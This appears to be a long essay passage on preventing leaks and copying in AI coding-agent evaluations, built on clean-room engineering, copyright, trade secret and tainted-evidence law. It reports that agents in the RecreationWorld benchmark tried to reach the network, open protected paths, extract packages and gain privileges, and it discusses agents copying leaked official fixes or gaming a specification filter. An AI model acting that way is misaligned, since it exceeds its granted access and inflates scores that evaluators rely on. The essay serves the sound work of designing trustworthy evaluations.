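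Trade secret law comes closer to what the evaluator needs, because a secret can be an idea. The Sedona Conference therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the specification must not even be derived from the barred information. This is difficult for a dirty team that has just studied that information. One suggested safeguard is to have the team link every requirement to public information or to know-how the company had already documented. An evaluator could likewise require every statement in a task description to cite a source older than the base state.

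Such citations would expose many leaks, but probably not the one in the Django example. Python's documentation describes how the dollar sign behaves, so the reading agent could cite a public source for its revealing sentence. The sentence is a hint because the agent chose that fact from thousands in the documentation. To catch it, the reviewer has to ask why the fact is in the specification.

This requires a reviewer who knows the answer. The Sedona Conference describes the resulting trade-off for human monitors. An outsider is more independent but may not recognise barred material, while an insider is more likely to recognise it but may favour the company. Even a well-informed reviewer can leak information when handling questions. If the reviewer has answered every other question but refuses to say whether the dollar sign is at fault, the refusal gives the building agent a clue. It would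 be safer to announce beforehand that the reviewer will answer only questions about required behaviour.

Coding benchmarks already resemble a clean room with no monitor, where the original bug report usually serves as the specification. A reviewer who had the real fix would have noticed within a minute that the Django task text contained the corrected pattern.

### Giving the roles to agents

Agents greatly reduce the work needed to separate reading the original software from building the new version. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a rigorous clean room requires two teams and often months or years of engineering, which used to discourage companies from rewriting other people's software. With AI tools, one developer rewrote the Python library chardet from a design document in about five days, although his procedure differed from a normal clean room in important ways. Reed Smith leaves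 open whether agents could legally serve as both the dirty and the clean team.

Agents suit these roles better than people do in one respect. Arney could not forget ADAPTER, so Altai had to find programmers who had never worked on OSCAR. An agent retains what it read during a run only while the harness keeps the history. After one agent has read the original, the operator can therefore end its run and start a building agent with an empty history and a new workspace. Both agents can use the same model, provided that it did not learn the barred material in training. The Sedona Conference likewise expects AI tools to reduce human contamination only if they were not trained on the protected information.

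The operator also has to keep the two workspaces separate, since any shared storage would be a second channel that the reviewer never sees. They need to keep the reading agent's transcript as evidence, but store it where the building agent cannot open it.

The filter can be a program, a person or another model. A program can search a specification for lines that also occur in the original, but it will miss a paraphrase. A model that can read the original is more likely to catch one. That model has then seen the original too, so it should send its objections back to the reading agent, as a human monitor does with the dirty team, and should not write anything for the building agent.

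The operator would do better to score the reading agent on whether its specification describes the required behaviour accurately than on whether the building agent succeeds. If the score depends on the building agent's success, the reading agent benefits from any hint that gets past the filter, and it learns from each rejected draft what the filter can detect.

Record-keeping is easier with agents because a complete transcript contains everything the building agent read during the run, whereas two engineers can talk over lunch without leaving a record. The transcript is better evidence of exposure than most human logs could be, although it doesn't cover what the model already knew.

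An agent's promise to follow the protocol is less reliable than a person's. Participants in a human clean room may sign such a promise, and an employee who breaks it can lose his job, but an agent faces no such penalty. The operator therefore has to enforce the barrier with file permissions and network blocks, so that it holds even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### Rebuilding software from its running interface

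*RecreationWorld*, published in September 2026, puts such a barrier into a benchmark. An agent receives a working application and has to build its own version, which hidden tests then compare with the original's behaviour. There are 250 tasks, divided equally among Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. On the desktop systems and Android, the agent can operate the application but is not supposed to see its source code. (Another benchmark, ProgramBench, runs coding agents in what *RecreationWorld* calls a "cleanroom container".)

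This arrangement needs no reading agent to write a specification, because the building agent can learn what it needs from the running application. That removes the risk of a specification that includes too much. The building agent can also click buttons and enter values as often as it likes, and it sees only how the application behaves.

On the grading side, the system that writes the hidden tests may still inspect the source code to decide what to cover, but each test must depend on something observable in the running application. Human reviewers check the tests against the original before the evaluators finalize the set. The tests then go only to the grader, so knowledge gained from the source code does not reach the building agent.

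The evaluators enforce the barrier by running the agent under an account with few privileges and using file permissions to protect the reference application and the tests. They check these restrictions from the agent's account before the run starts. On the desktop systems, they also block the agent's access to the internet. If an isolation check fails, they discard the run so that a fault in the workspace doesn't lower the model's score.

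The barrier is weaker on the other two platforms. On Android, an agent could in principle extract code from the installed application, and the evaluators had not yet confirmed that a filter blocked all network traffic. On the web, they cannot hide the page's code, because a browser needs it to display the page. They therefore protect only the tests and the recorded correct results, and cap the score at 10% if they detect that an agent has repackaged or replayed the original page. This requires them to judge how an agent used the code, which a clean room is meant to avoid by restricting who sees it.

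Agents did try to get past the barrier. The evaluators logged attempts to reach the network, open protected paths, extract installed packages or gain higher privileges, whether or not the attempts were blocked. GLM-5.3 had the highest average in all four categories, and its rate for protected paths was nearly twice the next highest. GPT-6 Astra ranked second for network attempts but lowest for protected paths. *RecreationWorld* concludes that evaluators cannot rely on agents to obey the prompt, so they need access controls and audits.

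Learning a program from its behaviour alone is difficult. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 58.1%, but passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of tasks. All the agents reproduced an interface's contents better than its behaviour. In one rebuilt photo program, the Undo command restored the arrangement of the pictures but left a rotated picture rotated. An agent that looked only at the opening screen would have missed this.

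In the best results, an agent could derive the application's calculations by testing it systematically. While rebuilding an Android step counter, GPT-6 Astra entered 0, 1, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,234 steps, then changed the user's weight and gender. It used the results to correct its energy conversion and rounding, and its version passed all 85 programmatic tests. Such testing was rare across the four models, which entered at least two different values in the same field of the original in only 13% to 17% of runs.

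The evaluators also compared the finished code with the originals on the four platforms where the source was hidden. They removed comments and standard boilerplate, then counted the lines that matched exactly. The median share of the original's lines that reappeared ranged from 0.014% on Ubuntu to 0.088% on Windows, and the highest share in any case was about 3.2%. The median rebuilt program had 16.9% as much code as the original, and many used a different interface toolkit.

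These figures make wholesale copying unlikely, whether from the workspace or from memory. They are weaker evidence against smaller borrowings. The desktop and Android applications are open source, so a model may have been trained on their code, and a line reproduced from memory with new variable names does not count as a match.

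## Independent creation: inferring copying from access and similarity

The line counts in *RecreationWorld* are most informative when they are low. If a rebuilt program had shared many lines with the original, the evaluators would still have had to find out why, because two programmers who solve the same problem may write the same code. Courts have long had to decide whether similarity came from copying, often in lawsuits about songs. When nobody saw the defendant copy, courts consider whether he had access to the earlier work and how similar the two works are.

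### The defence in three bodies of law

In US copyright law, independent creation is a complete defence. The trial judge in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about the song "Stairway to Heaven", told the jury that if two people independently create two works, "no matter how similar", the second infringes only if its author copied the first. The copyright owner therefore has to prove copying, and must also prove unlawful appropriation, meaning that the works are substantially similar in the elements that copyright protects.

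Trade secret law has a comparable limit. The U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery and espionage among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, but excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The Supreme Court had already held in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron* (1974) that the owner of a secret has no protection against someone who invents the same thing or works it out from the product. However, the defendant must actually have reverse engineered the secret or derived it independently. The US Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* advises prosecutors that it is no defense to claim that the secret "could have been discovered by reverse engineering".

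Patent law has no general defence of independent creation. Someone who builds a patented device infringes even if he invented it himself and never heard of the patent. In the *Kewanee* opinion, Chief Justice Burger described patent law as operating "against the world".

The three laws differ because they protect different things. Copyright protects an author's expression, and two authors who independently write the same text can each hold a copyright in it. Trade secret law protects against dishonest ways of obtaining a secret, and a person who works out the secret independently has done nothing dishonest. A patent protects the invention itself for a limited period, in return for its publication. Independent invention is not a general defence to patent infringement, because if it were, the inventor would have to prove that each rival had learned the invention from him.

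Access rules for agents resemble copyright and trade secret law, because they concern how the agent got its answer. Any agent may write `\Z` in the Django task if it derived it from permitted material. But an agent that copied the published fix has still broken the rules, even if it could have found the fix itself or the same line was available elsewhere. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) quotes the corresponding point about copyright, that you cannot defend copying a work by saying you would otherwise have copied it from another place.

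### How courts infer copying

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that access shows copying was possible, while similarities help to exclude innocent explanations such as coincidence or a shared older source. Two works may also resemble each other because they accurately depict the same thing, such as Grand Central Station at midday.

Ronald Selle had strong evidence of similarity but almost none of access. As Judge Cudahy (1984) recounts in *Selle v. Gibb*, Selle wrote the song "Let It End" in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. He later sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". His expert matched 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's first eight bars and testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. One of the Bee Gees mistook part of Selle's song for their own.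 The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the appeals court upheld the judge's decision.

Cudahy required some evidence of a reasonable possibility that the Bee Gees had heard the song. It makes no sense to infer access from similarity alone if the composer has kept his work locked away. Selle's expert had also not ruled out a common source for the two songs. On a tape, passages from both songs, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a Beatles song and earlier Bee Gees compositions sounded at least superficially alike. The Bee Gees had a recording of the session in which they built up their tune from fragments, and Selle did not contradict their account of that session.

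George Harrison could not deny having had access to the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", which had topped the US chart for five weeks and been a hit in England in 1963, seven years before the first recording of his "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) found the two songs virtually identical apart from one phrase. Both repeat one short motif four times and then repeat a second. Each motif was common, but Harrison's own expert had never come across them in this sequence. The first recording of "My Sweet Lord" also had the same grace note, a brief ornamental note, in the same place as "He's So Fine".

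Owen did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately. He concluded that Harrison's subconscious had supplied a tune that it knew had worked before, and he ruled that this was still infringement. The law professor Buccafusco argues for abandoning liability for subconscious copying in *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation, and It's a Good Thing, Too* (2023). An evaluator has less reason to excuse such copying, at least when judging a score, because a fix that a model recalls from training without noticing is just as poor a measure of debugging skill as one it recalls knowingly.

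### Does more access make copying more likely?

Some US courts applied the "inverse ratio rule", under which the owner has to show less similarity when the evidence of access is stronger. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had used it on and off since 1977. In *Skidmore*, Led Zeppelin's guitarist Jimmy Page admitted owning an album with the earlier song, "Taurus", on it, but denied knowing the song. The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus" but that the protected parts of the two songs were not similar enough. Skidmore appealed, partly because the judge had not told the jury about the inverse ratio rule.

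The Ninth Circuit abolished the rule in the appeal. It reasoned that the rule, taken to its logical end, would make similarity unnecessary once access was complete. The court also thought that access meant much less now that almost any song is available online, and that the rule gave popular works an unfair advantage. It still accepted that access can be circumstantial evidence of copying.

Balganesh and Menell (2022) argue in *Proving Copying* that the court rejected sound reasoning because earlier judges had misapplied it. When evidence of access was strong, those judges lowered the amount of protected material that a defendant must have taken to be liable. Access is relevant to whether the defendant copied at all, but not to that amount.

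Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, proves mathematically that this narrower version of the rule holds under natural assumptions. The probability that the defendant copied is the probability that he had access multiplied by the probability that he copied if he had access. Suppose the second probability, given the similarity between the works, is 0.7. If the probability of access is 0.6, the probability of copying is 0.42, below the civil standard of more likely than not. If better evidence raises the probability of access to 0.95, the probability of copying rises to about 0.67, which meets the standard with no change in the similarity.

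In this model, further evidence of access makes no difference once access is certain. With an agent, access is often certain because the transcript shows whether it opened the fix. The Ninth Circuit's concern about online access also applies to agents, since any agent with an open network connection can reach the Django repository.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule combines access and similarity in one calculation. It starts from the probability that the agent copied, judged on all the evidence except the match itself, and updates that probability in light of the match:

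P(copied | match) = P(match | copied) × P(copied) ÷ [P(match | copied) × P(copied) + P(match | independent) × P(independent)]

P(match | copied) is the probability of a match if the agent copied. "Independent" means any origin other than the barred fix, including an older source shared by both patches. The table uses invented figures for three situations.

| Situation | Probability of copying before seeing the match | Match if copied | Match if independent | Probability of copying after seeing the match |
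|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix within reach, distinctive patch | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Fix within reach, function forces the form | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Documented barrier, distinctive patch | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

In the first situation, a match is 45 times as likely if the agent copied as if it did not, so a modest suspicion becomes a strong one. In the second, there are few sensible ways to write the repair, so a match is only 1.5 times as likely if the agent copied, and it barely raises the probability that it did.

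The third patch is as distinctive as the first, but because of a barrier, the probability of copying was only 1% before the match. The match raises it to 31%. Copying is still the less likely explanation, but the increase is a good reason to check the barrier for leaks.

With the barrier in place, the chance that this agent copied is 31%, even though an independent agent would produce a match only 2% of the time. Reading the 0.02 as a 98% chance of copying confuses the probability of the evidence given the conclusion with the probability of the conclusion given the evidence. Even Balganesh and Menell make this mistake when they explain in words how to measure the strength of evidence, although their formula is correct.

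In music cases, nobody knows the numbers that belong in the table. *Of Bass Notes and Base Rates* objects to experts testifying that a similarity probably came from copying, because the experts do not know how often songs resemble each other or how often copying is the reason. It proposes excluding such testimony until someone has the data.

An evaluator can collect some of the data by repeating NEC's clean-room experiment with many agents in sealed workspaces. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) similarly compares a model with one that had no access to the protected work.

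If 30 of 50 sealed runs produce the official line, 60% is a reasonable estimate of the independent match rate. If none do, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, and lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 runs without a match. The count should include failed runs, because on a very hard task any correct answer is somewhat suspicious. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as a match, since a determined reviewer can find some shared detail in almost any two patches. A model in a sealed workspace still has what it remembers from training, so the result bears only on copying from outside the model.

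### When an agent's patch matches the official fix

For the Django username check, `\Z` is close to a forced choice once an agent has found the cause. Other repairs are possible, such as rejecting line breaks in a separate step, so only sealed runs would show how often agents choose `\Z`. But a reviewer should not conclude from the matching line alone that the agent copied it.

The similarity may also come from a common source. An agent that took `\Z` from the bug report in its task text would match the official fix without having opened it. A reviewer should therefore compare the patch with the task text and older documentation, as well as with the fix. The expert in Selle did not make the equivalent comparison.

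Details that the task does not require are much better evidence of copying. Cudahy mentions unexpected departures from the normal form, intricate passages and repeated errors. In a lawsuit over mannequin heads, the original had a second hairline because someone had first put the hairline in the wrong place, and the defendant's mannequin also had two. The equivalents in a patch are a misspelt comment, an unused import or an oddly named helper function. Claude Sonnet 4.6's repair of the other Django bug repeated the official explanatory comments, which no test required.

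Suppose the official Django fix had included a comment with a spelling mistake, and the agent's patch has the same mistake. Assume that an agent copying the fix would keep the mistake only half the time, because agents often tidy up text, and that an independent agent would make it once in a thousand patches. The shared mistake is then 500 times as likely if the agent copied. Combined with the forced line in the second row of the table, it raises the probability of copying from 0.27 to more than 0.99.

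A reviewer can multiply the strength of several details in this way only if the details are independent. Two matching function names may both follow from the project's naming conventions, in which case the second adds almost no evidence. A combination can also be stronger evidence than its parts suggest, as with Harrison's two motifs, which were each ordinary but unusual together.

Differences can also suggest copying. Cudahy cites a case about a copied catalogue whose copier had swapped and inverted words in a "crude effort to give the appearance of dissimilarity". If an agent's patch follows the official one statement by statement but renames every variable, a search for identical lines will find nothing. A reviewer who compares their structure will notice the resemblance, but must again ask how far the task dictated that structure.

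The details that best show copying often add nothing to the answer. A misspelt comment shared with the original fix is strong evidence of copying, but it repairs nothing. The line that does the whole repair proves very little if any correct fix would need it. In copyright law, a court may rely on unprotected details to infer copying, but it must then look at the protected ones to decide whether the defendant took too much. Once copying is clear, an evaluator likewise has to ask how much the agent gained from it.

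*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022) suggests a way to measure that gain. It defines similarity by comparing the effort needed to produce the later work with and without the original's creative content. An evaluator could compare how many steps or how much computing time agents need with and without access to the fix. For the Django bug, the difference might be large even though the copied text is two characters long, because most of the work is finding the cause.

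### Who should have to prove it

In a copyright case, the owner has to show that copying was more likely than not, though the defendant may have to answer a strong accusation. In the English case *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), which Balganesh and Menell discuss, the judge asked whether access and similarity together raised a strong enough possibility of copying to shift the burden of producing evidence. He found only speculative evidence that Ed Sheeran had heard the other song, and rejected the claim.

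These rules developed in disputes where the accuser has only the finished work and the defendant knows how he made it. An agent's operator is in a much stronger position than Selle was, because he has the full transcript. The agent keeps no records of its own and cannot call witnesses. An operator who accuses it of copying from the workspace should therefore have to identify the tool call that returned the fix. If the harness failed to record part of the run, that gap should not count against the agent.

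The transcript resembles the Bee Gees' work tape but is more complete, since the tape missed the very beginning of the composing. A reviewer must search the transcript for commands as well as displayed text, because a command like `git checkout` can restore a file from a later commit without printing any of it. If a complete transcript contains no step that could have brought in the fix, the agent did not copy the fix from the workspace, however closely its code matches.

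When a company publishes its own model's score but keeps the transcripts private, the burden should fall on the company, because outsiders have at most the patches. If outsiders can show that the agents could have accessed the fix and that several patches share telling details with it, the company should have to release the transcripts or let an auditor read them. Once a transcript shows that the agent opened the fix, the company should also have to show that the patch had another origin. US prosecutors bear a similar burden for their evidence after compelling a witness to testify (*Kastigar v. United States*, 1972).

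How much proof an evaluator needs depends on what they will do with it. A probability of 0.27 or 0.31 is far too low to call an agent a cheat, but it may be enough to justify rerunning a task or leaving it out of the score. If 100 passing patches each had a 0.3 probability of being copied, about 30 would be copies, though none would meet the civil standard of proof. An evaluator who removed only proven copies would keep all 100 and report an inflated score.

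## Tainted knowledge: what follows once barred information has been seen

Suppose the transcript shows that an agent opened the Django fix halfway through its task. The operator then has to decide whether the agent may go on. Altai kept Arney, who had read the ADAPTER code, away from the rewrite. Excluding the exposed person works when someone else can do the job, but a court cannot replace the only witness to a crime. A company director may also have been planning to sell shares before hearing bad news. Courts have therefore developed several rules for people with tainted knowledge, meaning knowledge they should not have or may not use. The rules differ in whether exposure alone is enough to stop a person, and in who has to prove that the information made a difference.

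### Derivative use

US prosecutors can force a witness to testify about his own crimes if they grant him immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), grand jury witnesses who had been granted immunity still refused to answer, arguing that only full immunity from prosecution could replace their constitutional right to silence. The Supreme Court held that narrower immunity was enough. The government may prosecute the witness later, but it may not use the testimony or anything it learned through it. This rules out derivative use, such as following a lead in the testimony to a new witness.

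The witnesses objected that nobody could detect all the subtle ways their testimony might help a prosecutor. The Court answered that a defendant only has to show that he testified under immunity on related matters. The prosecution must then prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony", so the defendant does not have to trust the prosecutors' good faith.

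This burden proved very heavy in the case of Oliver North, a former White House aide. In July 1987 North testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran, and television carried all six days live. Special prosecutor Lawrence Walsh later won convictions against him on three counts. Walsh had documented how he found his witnesses without North's help, and the trial judge thought this sufficient. The judge accepted that North's testimony had refreshed many witnesses' memories, but saw no problem as long as they told the truth.

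In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit appeals court threw out North's convictions. It wrote that *Kastigar* "addresses 'use,' not 'truth'", and that the content of a witness's testimony needs an independent source just as much as the witness's identity does. The court imagined a witness who has forgotten some events, listens to the defendant's immunised testimony and then remembers them. His evidence may be accurate, but the government would not have it without the defendant's testimony. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, came close to this example. He testified to Congress before North did, asked to return after hearing North, revised his account and recalled things he had not mentioned the first time. He then became a key witness at North's trial.

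The court ordered a new hearing to review the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Walsh could meet his burden by showing that a witness had never encountered North's testimony, or that Walsh had recorded the witness's evidence before any exposure. Warning witnesses to leave out what they had learned from North was not enough. In a second opinion, the D.C. Circuit added that it made no difference who had exposed a witness to the testimony. A witness who had only seen a newspaper headline might still be untainted. If a witness could not tell how much the exposure had affected him, his uncertainty would count against the prosecutor. At the new hearing in 1991, McFarlane said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and Walsh dropped the case.

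Walsh also lost his case against North's superior, John Poindexter, who had testified under immunity too. North, called as a witness, claimed that he could not separate his own memories from Poindexter's testimony. The trial judge concluded that North was lying to help an old colleague and let him testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit still reversed every conviction because Walsh had not shown that the trial was free of the immunised testimony.

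A full inquiry into taint takes a lot of time and work. After a shooting in Baghdad in 2007, American security guards gave compelled statements to State Department investigators, and other witnesses later read them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard twenty-five witnesses over three weeks to examine how the statements had affected the case. It found taint in testimony, physical evidence and even one guard's written journal, according to the D.C. Circuit (2011). The appeals court sent the case back because the judge had rejected whole testimonies when perhaps only parts of them were tainted. An inquiry is much easier if one untainted witness can support the whole case. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), the trial judge had found that the indictment rested entirely on a witness who knew none of the barred information when he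 testified.

### Three ways to cure taint

Prosecutors can sometimes use evidence that the police first learned of improperly. In cases about illegal searches and interrogations, the Supreme Court has recognised three ways to remove the taint.

The first is an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents entered a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales that turned out to be marijuana. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and went back to seize the bales. The Court was willing to accept the seizure if the warrant was independent of the first entry, meaning that what the agents saw had neither prompted them to apply for the warrant nor influenced the magistrate who issued it.

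An agent could try something similar with the Django bug. It reads `\Z` in a later commit, looks up the dollar sign in Python's documentation, and cites the documentation as its source. The citation is accurate, but the agent knew what to look up because it had seen the fix. The case would be different if the agent had written "check what the dollar sign matches" in its plan before opening the commit.

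In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective had improperly persuaded a murder suspect to lead the police to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area and would have reached the spot within hours. The Court admitted the evidence under the inevitable discovery rule, because the prosecution had shown that lawful searchers would probably have found the body anyway. The rule depends on what *would* have happened, so it is not enough to claim that the agent *could* have found the Django bug without help. Someone who stole a trade secret cannot use that defence either.

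A court has also applied this reasoning to compelled interviews. As Venable (2019) describes, a New York judge found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation of a Deutsche Bank trader to the bank's own lawyers. She still upheld his conviction, because the government would have uncovered the evidence anyway. (An appeals court later ordered the trader's acquittal for a different reason: prosecutors had "failed to prove" any criminal conduct, as Feldberg and Carwile (2024) recount.)

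The third cure is attenuation, which applies when the link between the wrong and the evidence has become very weak. Federal agents arrested Wong Sun unlawfully. Several days after his release, he returned voluntarily and made a statement. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the Court quoted an earlier case and allowed the statement because the connection with the arrest had "become so attenuated as to dissipate the taint".

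Attenuation is of little use for an agent. Wong Sun was free for several days and had time to decide what to do, and people also forget. If the harness still sends the full history, an agent that read the fix at step 40 receives the same text again at step 200, so the number of steps in between is no evidence that the fix has lost its influence.

### Excluding the person

Courts can also bar an exposed person from work in which the information would be useful. When a lawyer moves to a firm that opposes a former client, the American Bar Association's model rules generally disqualify that lawyer from the matter. The rest of the firm may continue if it promptly screens the lawyer from the case, gives them no share of the fee and notifies the former client in writing. Unlike a clean room, which isolates a team that hasn't seen the information, this screen isolates the person who has. Some US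 states accept such screens only with the former client's consent.

Patent lawsuits create a harder problem, because a lawyer may need to read a competitor's secrets to conduct the case and may also write patent applications for the same client. Charles Macedo did both for Island Intellectual Property, which had sued Deutsche Bank over patents on a banking service and had nineteen related applications pending. Deutsche Bank wanted a prosecution bar, which would keep anyone who read its technical secrets from working on patent applications in that field until a year after the lawsuit ended. The trial court imposed the bar on Island's other lawyers but exempted Macedo.

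In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, divided the burden of proof. A party that wants to bar lawyers who see its secrets from patent work must show that the bar's scope, duration and subject matter fit the risk. A party that wants an exemption must show that its lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve decisions in which the secrets would be useful, and that losing him would do more harm than the risk of inadvertent use. A lawyer who only files paperwork could qualify, but one who decides what the applications claim probably could not. The court sent the case back because the record did not show clearly what Macedo, the lawyer in question, did.

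The Federal Circuit quoted an earlier opinion that people find it very hard to "selectively suppress information once learned", however good their intentions. Juo and Pitman (2010), in *A Prosecution Bar in Patent Litigation Should Be the Exception*, argue against making bars routine and note that trial courts had disagreed about whether patent work alone justified one. Hricik and Germano (2014) call the *Deutsche Bank* procedure confusing.

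A court can also keep someone out of a job because of the confidential information they know. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its pricing and marketing plans for 1995. In November 1994 he accepted a senior post at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. PepsiCo sued before he could start. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the job until the end of May 1995 and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets.

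PepsiCo had to show only that the new job would inevitably lead Redmond to rely on what he knew, for instance by anticipating PepsiCo's prices, and not that he had disclosed anything. Redmond had promised to keep the secrets and to consult Quaker's lawyers in doubtful cases. The trial judge did not trust him, partly because he had misled PepsiCo about the job offer, and observed that the only practical check would be Redmond's own word. The appeals court cautioned that taking a similar job with a competitor is not enough by itself.

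Courts disagree about this doctrine, known as inevitable disclosure. Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) points out that Redmond had never agreed not to work for a competitor. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose such an agreement on an employee after the fact. The federal trade secrets statute of 2016 allows courts to restrict a person's employment only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. A court can also prohibit disclosure without keeping the employee from the new job. An Ohio court did this in an older case, *Goodrich v. Wohlgemuth*, even though there was no evidence that the employee had disclosed secrets to his new employer (Halligan, 2026).

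### Awareness or use

Harvey Pegram was a director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer, and owned 869,897 of its shares. At a board meeting on September 14, 1989, according to the revised minutes, the directors heard that the company's largest customer would probably cut or end its orders. Pegram had reasons to sell shares that predated this news. He sold 20,000 over the following two weeks, before the company announced the news, and avoided a loss of $17,625.

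The Eleventh Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Richard F. Adler* (1998) records Pegram's explanation that he was selling to buy a truck for his son's business. He had obtained approval from the company's lawyer on August 4 and discussed the sale with his broker on September 1, and an agreement had prevented him from selling before mid-September. The SEC, the US securities regulator, argued that all this was irrelevant because a director breaks the law if he trades while knowingly possessing inside information, whether or not it influenced him.

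The court rejected the SEC's position and required proof that the trader had used the information. But it held that trading while possessing it creates a strong inference of use, which the trader can rebut with evidence such as an earlier plan. In a later case, the Eleventh Circuit (2004) repeated that possession at the time of the trade is only part of what the SEC must prove. According to an article on FindLaw, the SEC had once taken a similar position, treating possession as grounds for an inference that the trader could contest, but later declared possession sufficient.

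In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, under which a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if he is aware of it when he trades. He has a defence if the trade follows a binding contract, an instruction to a broker or a written plan that he made in good faith before learning the information. Since 2023, directors and officers who adopt a plan have had to wait at least 90 days before trading under it. Pegram's conversation with his broker would probably not qualify for the defence unless it amounted to an instruction.

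### Three kinds of rule

Most of these rules fall into three kinds. *PepsiCo* is a hybrid, because the court relied on a prediction of future use instead of proof of past use.

| Rule | Where courts or regulators apply it | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone disqualifies | A lawyer facing a former client in the same matter; trading under Rule 10b5-1 without an earlier plan | The accuser proves exposure |
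| Use must be shown | Employee cases in states that reject inevitable disclosure | The accuser proves actual or threatened use |
| Exposure shifts the burden | Immunised testimony; insider trading under *Adler* | The accuser proves exposure, then the exposed side has to answer |

A rule based on exposure alone is easy to apply, because nobody has to work out how someone used the information. The D.C. Circuit describes a case in which a woman gave a grand jury some 200 pages of immunised testimony, and the same grand jury indicted her two years later. The court in that case reversed her conviction without asking whether the jurors had used the testimony, since examining their minds would be "both impractical and unpalatable". Such a rule also discourages people from looking at barred information. But it treats an accidental glimpse like weeks of study, and other courts have refused to extend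 it to prosecutors, because one careless reading would then give the immunised witness complete immunity. The dissenting judge in North's case warned that a witness who wanted the prosecution to fail could make his own evidence unusable by deliberately listening to the immunised testimony.

Requiring proof of use protects innocent people, such as an employee who changes jobs and keeps his promises. But the exposed person usually controls the evidence and may not know what influenced him. McFarlane could at least compare two versions of his testimony, whereas Redmond would have had no earlier version of his decisions at Quaker to compare.

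Shifting the burden of proof to the exposed side makes sense when that side is better able to keep records. That side can still offer an innocent explanation, which Pegram could support with the dates of his conversations. But if nobody kept records before the exposure, the burden may be impossible to meet, and the rule then works almost like automatic disqualification, as Walsh's two failed prosecutions illustrate.

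Under several of these rules, the most useful evidence is a record from before the exposure, such as a trading plan or a witness's earlier statement. Agents have an advantage here because the harness automatically keeps a transcript, and the part from before the agent opened the fix shows what it had already found out.

If an agent has seen the answer to a test, that should normally be enough to disqualify the run. The same rule would be harsh for a person, who might lose a job or a career, but an evaluator who discards an agent's run usually loses only some computing time and can start another. An accusation of misconduct still requires more than proof that the agent saw the answer. When a run is too expensive to repeat, it makes sense to shift the burden of proof instead, because the agent's earlier drafts may show that it had already solved the problem.

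### When an agent finds the answer halfway

Suppose the agent knows that the bad usernames end in a line break, but not why they pass the check. At step 40 it looks at the file's history to find out who wrote the pattern. The operator forgot to remove the later commits, so the output includes the fix, which uses `\Z`, and the agent has now seen the whole answer. If it had seen only a commit title that restated the symptom, this would resemble the newspaper headline in North's case, and the agent could continue.

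The agent could stop and report the leak to the operator, which keeps the fix out of any further work. The operator then has to decide how to count the stopped run. If it counts as a failure, an agent that reports the leak does worse than one that says nothing and copies the line. If it always leads to a new attempt, an agent that is about to fail benefits from opening a barred file. A sensible compromise is to allow a new attempt after accidental exposure and count a deliberate search for the answer as a failure.

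The agent could also continue and disclose what it saw. This is usually best for a user who only wants working software and doesn't object to the source, because the user gets the repair and knows where it came from. In a test, the final patch no longer measures whether the agent could find the bug. The evaluator can still grade the draft from step 39, just as a prosecutor can rely on testimony recorded before the exposure. Here, that draft would fail because the agent had not found the cause.

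The disclosure should state what the agent saw and at which step. A statement that the agent did not rely on the fix is worth little, for the same reason that Redmond's promise was. The operator also cannot solve the problem by telling the agent to ignore what it saw, just as warnings to witnesses did not satisfy the court in North's case. An agent that tries to obey might avoid `\Z` and strip the line breaks in a separate step. Its patch would look different from the official one, but the agent would still have learned the cause of the bug from the fix.

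Discarding a run in which the agent saw a leaked answer can distort the average score. Agents probably search more widely when they are stuck, so they may come across leaked answers more often on hard tasks. Discarding those runs then removes hard tasks from the score.

In an invented example, an agent solves 40 of 50 easy tasks without seeing any answers. On 25 of 50 hard tasks, it finds the official fix and passes. It solves 5 of the other 25 hard tasks on its own, and would have solved 5 of the first 25 without the fix. Its measured score is therefore 70%, although its true score is 50%.

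| Treatment of the 25 exposed runs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 70% |
| Count them as failures | 45% |
| Discard them | 60% |
| Rerun each once without the leaked fix | 50% |
| Rerun each up to three times and accept any pass | 57% |

Only the single rerun gives the right figure. The last row assumes each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, so three attempts give a 49% chance of at least one pass. An operator who repeats exposed runs until they succeed therefore gives the agent an unfair advantage. The operator should fix the number of reruns in advance and apply it to every exposed run, whatever the result.

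### Rolling back and running again

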